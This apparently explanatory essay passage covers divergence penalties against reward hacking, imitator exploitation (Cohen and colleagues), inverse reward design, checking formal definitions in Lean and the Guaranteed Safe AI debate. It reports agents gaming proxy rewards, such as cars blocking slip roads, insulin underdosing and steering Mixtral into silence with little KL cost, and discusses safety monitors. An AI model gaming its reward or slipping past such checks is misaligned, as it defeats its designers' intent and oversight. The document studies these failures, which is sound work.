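Chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ π(x)²/π₀(x) − 1, penalises increases in rare responses much more heavily than KL divergence does. For the worthless response that became 10,000 times as common, χ² is about 1, compared with a KL of 0.0008.

A 0.01-quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as under the reference model, and its χ² divergence from that model is 99 and its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Each of these numbers could serve as a limit, but the limits differ greatly in how common they would let a response become. The table shows this for a response that the reference model gives once in 100 million times.

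| Limit | Highest possible frequency |
|---|---|
| No response more than 100 times as likely | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| χ² of at most 99 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| KL of at most 4.6 | about 28% |

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses χ² to prove a bound on true reward. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Outside those, the two may differ by any amount. It measures both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy.

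1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward.
2. A policy whose divergence from the base is χ² can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ².
3. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

If r is 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 1 with a χ² of 2 must raise the true reward by at least 0.19. With a χ² of 5, the lower bound is −0.43, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound holds only if the policy never does anything the base policy never does.

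The effect of a divergence penalty depends on what it compares. Penalties in language-model training compare the probabilities of actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues compare visit counts, which also record the situations a policy reaches. In a simulation of diabetes care where the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy by its actions, yet the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt.

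Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads to keep motorway traffic moving freely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
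| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by maximising the proxy without restriction. The χ² penalty did best on the insulin and tomato tasks, but its lead on the chatbot task is smaller than the variation between runs. On the pandemic task it recovered little of what training on the true reward could achieve, because staying near a mediocre base policy rules out most of the improvement. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer could not do. The "true" reward in the chatbot task was itself a larger reward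 model, and they did not train on it directly because they found that it could also be gamed with enough optimisation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that policies trained by this method still sometimes entered situations that the base policy never reaches, where the correlation provides no guarantee. The method uses a neural network to estimate how much a policy differs from the base policy, and the original training schedule had undertrained that network. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

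Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the worst true reward consistent with a correlation of r. In the example with a χ² of 2, their exact worst case guarantees a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.19, but the difference can be larger when χ² is smaller. Their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and were competitive on the actual true reward. The designer still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled way to do so exists. They used values from 0.3 to 0.9 for different tasks.

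### Gaming the restriction or the base

A limit on divergence formally defines what counts as staying close to trusted behaviour, so a search can game it. The policy that gave slightly less insulin each time met a definition of closeness that compared only actions. The base can also be at fault. A language model's base is usually a program trained to predict what people write, and it may give some probability to things that no trusted person would do.

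Suppose a trusted driver never crosses a solid line, but a program that imitates the driver does so one time in 1,000. A policy identical to the program has zero KL from the program but infinite KL from the driver. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this gap is widest in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves and favours simpler ones.

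1. For any hypothesis H, there is another, H′: behave as H says until some event E happens, then maximise reward.
2. If E and the reward are easy to describe, H′ is only slightly more complicated than H, so the imitator cannot dismiss it.
3. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
4. After E, an agent can adopt the maximising behaviour at a modest cost in KL.

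If H′ takes 20 more bits to describe than H, the imitator's prior probability for H′ is about a millionth of its prior for H, and the penalty for switching is at most about 14 over the agent's whole lifetime. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student played by Mixtral, and rewarded it for positive replies from the student. Mixtral also served as the reference model, with a limit on KL divergence of 10 or 20 per conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the full reward. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, so many of these neutral replies fitted into one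 conversation. Nearly all the KL divergence came at the start, because once a conversation has gone silent, Mixtral predicts more silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that agents can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with little KL divergence, but silence is very different from the catastrophic strategies in the theorem.

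The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic base, which keeps every plausible model of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives a driver an 80% chance of braking and a 20% chance of swerving, and another gives a 100% chance of braking, the base brakes 80% of the time, never swerves, and asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. If a correct model is among the plausible ones, a KL limit measured from this base is at least as strict as one measured from the real person. The exact method needs too much computation to run, and nobody has found a practical approximation that keeps the guarantee.

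### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated objective as evidence about what its designer wants, but only in the settings the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never considers lava, and her reward doesn't penalise it.

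The method assumes that Alice is likely to choose an objective that leads to good behaviour in the training setting. The probability that she states the objective w̃ when she wants w is proportional to exp(β × V). Here V is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β measures how good she is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then turns her stated objective into probabilities for what she really wants. There was no lava in training, so every possible value for lava fits her choice equally well, and the robot remains uncertain about that value.

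The robot then picks the route with the best worst case. Suppose each step takes away 1 point of reward, a direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps. If the lava might be harmless or might take away another 10 points, the robot could lose as many as 14 points on the direct route but only 8 on the detour, so it takes the detour. A robot that took the reward literally would take the direct route across the lava.

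Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, in small simulated worlds, their robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified terrain, since the program could mistake lava for the target. The method also assumes that the true objective is among those the robot considers. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

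In a simple approximation that shows the connection with imitation, the robot works out what the stated objective would make it do in training, treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations, and infers from them what Alice wants.

### Compared with changing the definition

Redefinition requires recognising the bad cases and describing what they have in common. Replication needs no such description, but it does need a source of behaviour that is already good enough, and some estimate of how often that source does harm or how well the proxy tracks the true reward. For sorting, a two-clause definition is much easier to write than a trustworthy distribution over programs. Replication is easier for "low impact", because nobody has a satisfactory definition but people carry out many tasks every day without doing much damage. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* argues that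 it is unnecessary to find an objective that is safe for a capable system to maximise, and extremely hard even for a task as small as duplicating a strawberry. That is a reason to look beyond redefinition, though the post favours using rewards to shape what a system cares about, which is different from limiting its distance from a base.

A formal definition still gives an answer in a new situation, but the answer may be wrong. A restriction based on past behaviour can instead make the system stick to what is familiar, choose the safest option or ask for help. This is safer but misses opportunities, and it only works if the system treats the situation as new. The imitators that Cohen and colleagues criticise keep making predictions where they have little evidence, and the agent exploits those predictions.

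Proofs are available for both strategies. A proof about a sorting program covers every input, but it is useless if the specification is wrong. The quantilizer's bound holds for any kind of harm, even kinds nobody has defined, much as the simulator definition of secrecy covers every fact about a message without listing any. But the bound assumes that the base is rarely harmful, which no proof establishes, and it limits only the average harm. If the risk is one in 10,000 per change, a system that makes a million changes would still be expected to delete the tests about 100 times.

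## Making a proof less dependent on its definitions

Most theorems, unlike the quantilizer's bound, depend on particular definitions. Mathematicians and programmers have ways to catch errors in a definition early, and ways to prove a result so that fewer of those errors matter.

### Testing a definition

A test lemma is a small theorem that somebody proves only to check a definition. Paulson points out in *The concept of definition* that proving all widgets are stable is of little use if there are no widgets, or if everything is stable. He recommends proving a definition's basic properties, both positive and negative, before starting a big proof, for example that one structure is a group and another is not. Later proofs can then rely on these facts instead of the definition's details.

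*Formal Conjectures* follows this advice on a large scale. It contains 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that establish basic facts about new definitions. Together these make up 36.4% of the collection, and about 98% of them have proofs.

A positive test, in this case a lemma stating that the integers have polynomial growth, would have caught one of the collection's early errors. A walk from 0 of at most n steps of size 1 can reach 2n + 1 integers, which is at most 3n when n is at least 1. But the first Lean definition of polynomial growth also applied the limit at n = 0, where 3n is 0 and the starting point is already reachable. No other limit of the permitted form, C × nᵈ, works for the integers either, so the definition wrongly excluded them.

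Test lemmas cover only the cases that somebody thinks of, and a person who overlooked a case when writing the definition may overlook it again when writing the tests. Two other checks are easier to automate. A vacuity check looks for at least one case that meets all of a theorem's conditions. A mutation check alters a correct case to make it wrong, then tests whether the definition rejects it.

Lahiri describes mutation checks for the specification of a program that finds the common elements of two lists. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. The specification rejects the output if a mutation adds a 5, but still accepts it if a mutation deletes the 3. Across the whole evaluation, automated checks also found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

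The result of a mutation check depends on which mutations are used, so they need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Some alterations may not be mistakes at all. For example, reversing 2, 3 to get 3, 2 produces a wrong output only if the user cares about the order.

### Four definitions of "prime"

Suppose a mathematician wants a machine-checked proof that every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by a prime. She defines p as prime if no number from 2 to p − 1 divides it. An automatic prover returns a one-line proof that uses p = 1. There are no numbers from 2 to 0, so 1 meets the definition, and 1 divides everything. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish the theorem she meant, because she didn't intend to count 1 as prime.

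She then writes test lemmas stating that 2, 3 and 7 are prime and that 0, 1, 6 and 15 are not. Her definition fails for 0 and 1, so she starts to revise it.

| Draft | Definition of "p is prime" | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number from 2 to p − 1 divides p | 0 and 1 | None |
| 2 | p > 1, and no number from 1 to p − 1 divides p | None | Every prime |
| 3 | p > 1, and no number d ≥ 2 with d × d < p divides p | 4, 9, 25 and all other squares of primes | None |
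| 4 | p > 1, and no number d ≥ 2 with d × d ≤ p divides p | None | None |

In the second draft she adds the condition p > 1 but accidentally starts the range at 1. Since 1 divides everything, no number counts as prime. This draft passes all the negative tests but fails the positive ones. It also fails a vacuity check, because no number meets the definition. Without these checks, she could have proved that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and also that every such prime is even.

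The third draft is meant to test divisors only up to a number's square root, which is enough because any number greater than 1 that is not prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root. But she writes "<" where she needs "≤", and all seven test lemmas still pass. A mutation check can expose the error by multiplying primes together, including each prime by itself, since the product of two primes is never prime. The first product, 2 × 2 = 4, counts as prime under the third draft but not under the fourth, which correctly excludes all such products.

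The mathematician decided that 1 is not prime when she wrote the test lemma, and none of these checks establishes it. Some earlier mathematicians counted 1 as prime. Modern ones exclude it largely because a number like 6 would otherwise have many factorisations into primes, such as 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

### Independent definitions and shared axioms

Checking individual numbers cannot rule out an error that affects only very large ones, but a proof that two definitions are equivalent covers every number. A good second definition of a prime p is that p > 1 and, whenever p divides a product a × b, it divides a or b. The number 6 is not prime by this definition because it divides 2 × 3 but neither 2 nor 3. The fourth draft is about the numbers that divide p, while this definition is about the numbers p divides, so the same mistake is unlikely to occur in both.

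The two definitions can still share an omission. If she leaves "p > 1" out of both, they are equivalent, but both wrongly accept 0 and 1. Their equivalence also depends on which numbers they are applied to. They disagree about 2 among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. There, 2 has no proper factors, but it divides 6 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5) without dividing either factor.

When several reasonable definitions aren't equivalent, a mathematician can try to prove the theorem under each. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures encourage contributors to write more than one formal version of an ambiguous claim. If the answer is the same for every version, nobody has to decide which one the author meant. A mathematician can sometimes cover a range of readings at once by assuming only the weakest reading of a theorem's conditions and proving the strictest reading of its conclusion.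 This resembles a squeezing argument, but it doesn't require the two readings to be equivalent.

Another approach is to prove a theorem for everything that satisfies a few agreed axioms. For example, one way to construct the real numbers defines each one as roughly the set of all fractions below it, so 1 is a member of √2. Another defines each one as a collection of sequences of fractions, so 1 is not a member of √2. Mathematicians don't want theorems about real numbers to depend on this difference.

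Both constructions satisfy the axioms of a complete Archimedean ordered field. These describe ordinary arithmetic and order, and rule out gaps and infinitely large numbers. Paulson notes that the axioms determine the real numbers up to isomorphism, meaning that any two structures that satisfy them differ only in what their members are made of. A theorem that follows from the axioms is therefore true of both constructions.

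Few concepts have universally accepted axioms this strong. For "low impact", people might agree on little more than that doing nothing should incur no penalty. But even a weak axiom can support a useful negative result. If a penalty depends only on what one agent does, and doing nothing incurs no penalty, then an agent that has already built a successor can do nothing without penalty, whatever the successor does. The loophole that Armstrong's second robot exploits therefore exists in every penalty of this kind, not just in one formula.

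Axioms can also contradict one another, in which case every theorem that assumes them is vacuous. A vacuity check rules this out by constructing one example that satisfies all the axioms.

### Statements fixed in advance

A person who writes both a statement and its proof may choose an easier statement without noticing. Someone else can prevent this by publishing the statement first. A recent example is the Clay problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, where a proof of any one of four alternative statements counts as a solution.

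| Alternative | Setting | Outside force | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited space | None | Every smooth initial flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | A flow that repeats regularly in every direction | None | The same |
| C | Unlimited space | Smooth force allowed | Some initial flow and force have no such solution |
| D | A flow that repeats regularly in every direction | Smooth force allowed | The same |

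In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved C and D using a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinks and speeds up without limit in finite time, while its energy stays finite. AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and check it in Lean. The documentation for OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* states that both results hold for every positive viscosity and directs readers to instructions for checking them with Comparator.

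OpenAI changed only details of the Formal Conjectures statement, such as its notation and imports, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The collection has served the same purpose for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps defined by polynomials. This safeguard matters because an error in the Lean statement is more likely to cause a failure than a bug in Lean, as one reader commented on Lance Fortnow's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

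A statement can be public for a long time and still be wrong. An earlier collection also had a Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Kim Morrison pointed out in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that this version took a single problem, with the initial conditions already included, and asserted that it either has a smooth solution or breaks down. If "breaks down" means that there is no smooth solution, logic alone proves the statement. The Clay problem instead requires proving one particular alternative.

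About ten months later, somebody claimed to have a proof that relied on this collection. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Tomas Skrivan asked whether experts had checked the formal statement and said he thought it was wrong. Settling on a statement in advance prevents later changes, but someone competent still has to check that it is right.

The meaning of a statement can also depend on the answer the solver supplies. Suppose the task is to fill in the blank in "1/2 × 2 = __". With fractions, the answer is 1. In Lean's natural numbers, division rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the answer is 0. Lean normally uses both sides of the equation, including the supplied answer, to infer which kind of number it is about, so it would accept either answer. Contributors to Formal Conjectures avoid this by declaring the kind of number before anyone supplies the answer.

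### Attacking a statement from both sides

Searching for both a proof and a disproof, as AlphaProof does for Formal Conjectures, can expose a faulty statement before anyone relies on it. This helped contributors correct a draft of Erdős problem 918. The draft asked for a graph with ℵ₂ points that needs ℵ₂ colours, although every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs exactly ℵ₀. Here ℵ₀ is the infinity of the whole numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinities.

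If a part may leave out lines, it can consist of any ℵ₁ points with no lines between them. Such a part needs only one colour, so no graph meets the requirement that every part with ℵ₁ points needs exactly ℵ₀ colours. Commenters on the Erdős Problems website noticed this, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the version in which a part must keep all its lines. The corrected question asks for parts that need at most ℵ₀ colours. One of Erdős's two sources for the problem includes "at most", but the other does not.

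This check requires the two sides to be exact opposites. OpenAI gave alternatives A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents, and C and D to others. It describes the first pair as leading to a proof and the second to a disproof, but a proof of C does not disprove A, because A is about flows without an outside force and C allows one.

### Guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want to prove that powerful AI systems are safe, which requires definitions that are much harder to test than "prime". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

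- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to safety, and represent what people do not know.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It might limit the probability of a serious accident, for example.
- A verifier produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

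Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence that an AI system is safe. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This helps only if the specifications don't all omit the same kind of harm, just as using several definitions of a mathematical concept helps only if they don't all have the same flaw.

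In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the verifier is easy compared with specifying harm and modelling the world. His example of what verification can do now is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

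Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have the models that stronger guarantees would need. Suppose a machine that makes DNA must come with a proof that its products will not harm people. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Misinformation is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether to include genuine photographs that mislead people when presented out of context. Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the machine is the one the proof describes.

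Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the advocates' actual one, which was to build machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much more realistic, because developers can check each order against a list of forbidden sequences. But "not on the list" is a proxy for "harmless", and somebody could design a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. The narrower guarantee is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the machines cannot make anything harmful.

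### Models that are cautious instead of exact

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, which means it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for other things too.

For example, suppose an AI system controls a chemical tank that is now at 76°C and must stay below 100°C. Each time the system opens a valve, the temperature rises by 7°C, but the engineers know only that the rise is between 5°C and 9°C. Their model allows any rise in that range. Opening the valve twice leads to at most 94°C, so the verifier approves it. Opening it three times could lead to 103°C in the model, so the verifier rejects it, although the real temperature would reach only 97°C. The guarantee holds without an exact figure, but the verifier forbids some safe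 actions. If a worn valve raises the temperature by 12°C each time, however, the approved plan reaches 100°C and breaks the limit.

Ammann describes two further protections. A monitor can compare what happens with what the model predicts, and hand control to a more cautious system if they differ. In the example, the monitor would detect the 12°C rise after the first opening and could prevent the second. Developers can also verify a system for only a short period, and shut it down unless they can verify it again. She adds that a guarantee can allow some failures, for example by proving that the failure rate is at most 1%.

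A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations of this kind are feasible without being vacuous, and said that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The objection to monitoring seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. But a monitor can act too late if the first surprise is already a disaster.

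The first point is more serious. Another commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which a person might respond to any message in any way would be sound, but the verifier could never approve a message, since any message might lead to harm. A useful model has to rule out some responses, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The proposal therefore looks much more promising for tanks and valves than for systems that talk to people.

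Learning a world model from data does not remove the difficulty. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe to plan with. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models whose error people can measure. If the engineers knew that a learned model of the tank was never wrong by more than 1°C per opening, they could widen its range by that amount. They would need to know this even for conditions the tank has never been in.

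AI systems have become far better at proving theorems since Dickson wrote, which helps with the verifier. Ammann expects them to speed up the writing of world models too. Dickson thinks AI powerful enough to transform modelling would arrive too late to help.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and argues that no specification of harm can be complete. The central argument, given only as a proof sketch, is that harm is external to any specification and so must contain information that the specification lacks. But this reasoning would also rule out a complete specification of sorting. What people mean by a sorted list is external to the specification too, yet the two clauses capture it for lists of numbers. Young's medical example is more convincing. When doctors must choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries, people disagree about which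 choice does less harm, so no specification could match all their judgements.

### Questions for the user

Every practice leaves a decision that no prover can make.

| Practice | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Test lemmas | Which cases belong to the concept |
| Vacuity and mutation checks | Whether an altered case is really wrong |
| Independent definitions | Whether they could share an omission |
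| Agreed axioms | Whether the axioms are true of the concept |
| A statement fixed in advance | Whether it asks the intended question |
| Attacks from both sides | Whether an easy proof reveals a faulty statement or an easy problem |
| A guarantee for an AI system | Which risks are acceptable, and whether the model allows for everything that could happen |

Lahiri tries to make these judgements easier to obtain through intent formalisation, which he defines as automatically translating what a user wants into specifications a machine can check. These range from a few examples, to conditions that a program checks as it runs, to full logical descriptions that a verifier can use. Since only the user can say whether a specification is right, software should ask about the points where a misunderstanding is most likely.

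TiCoder does this by generating several candidate programs and looking for inputs on which they disagree. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

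The study was small and used short, self-contained problems. TiCoder also produces no questions if all its candidate programs make the same wrong assumption. It relies on a user who can settle each question with a yes or no. But Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide on safety specifications through collective deliberation, where people may give different answers to the same question.
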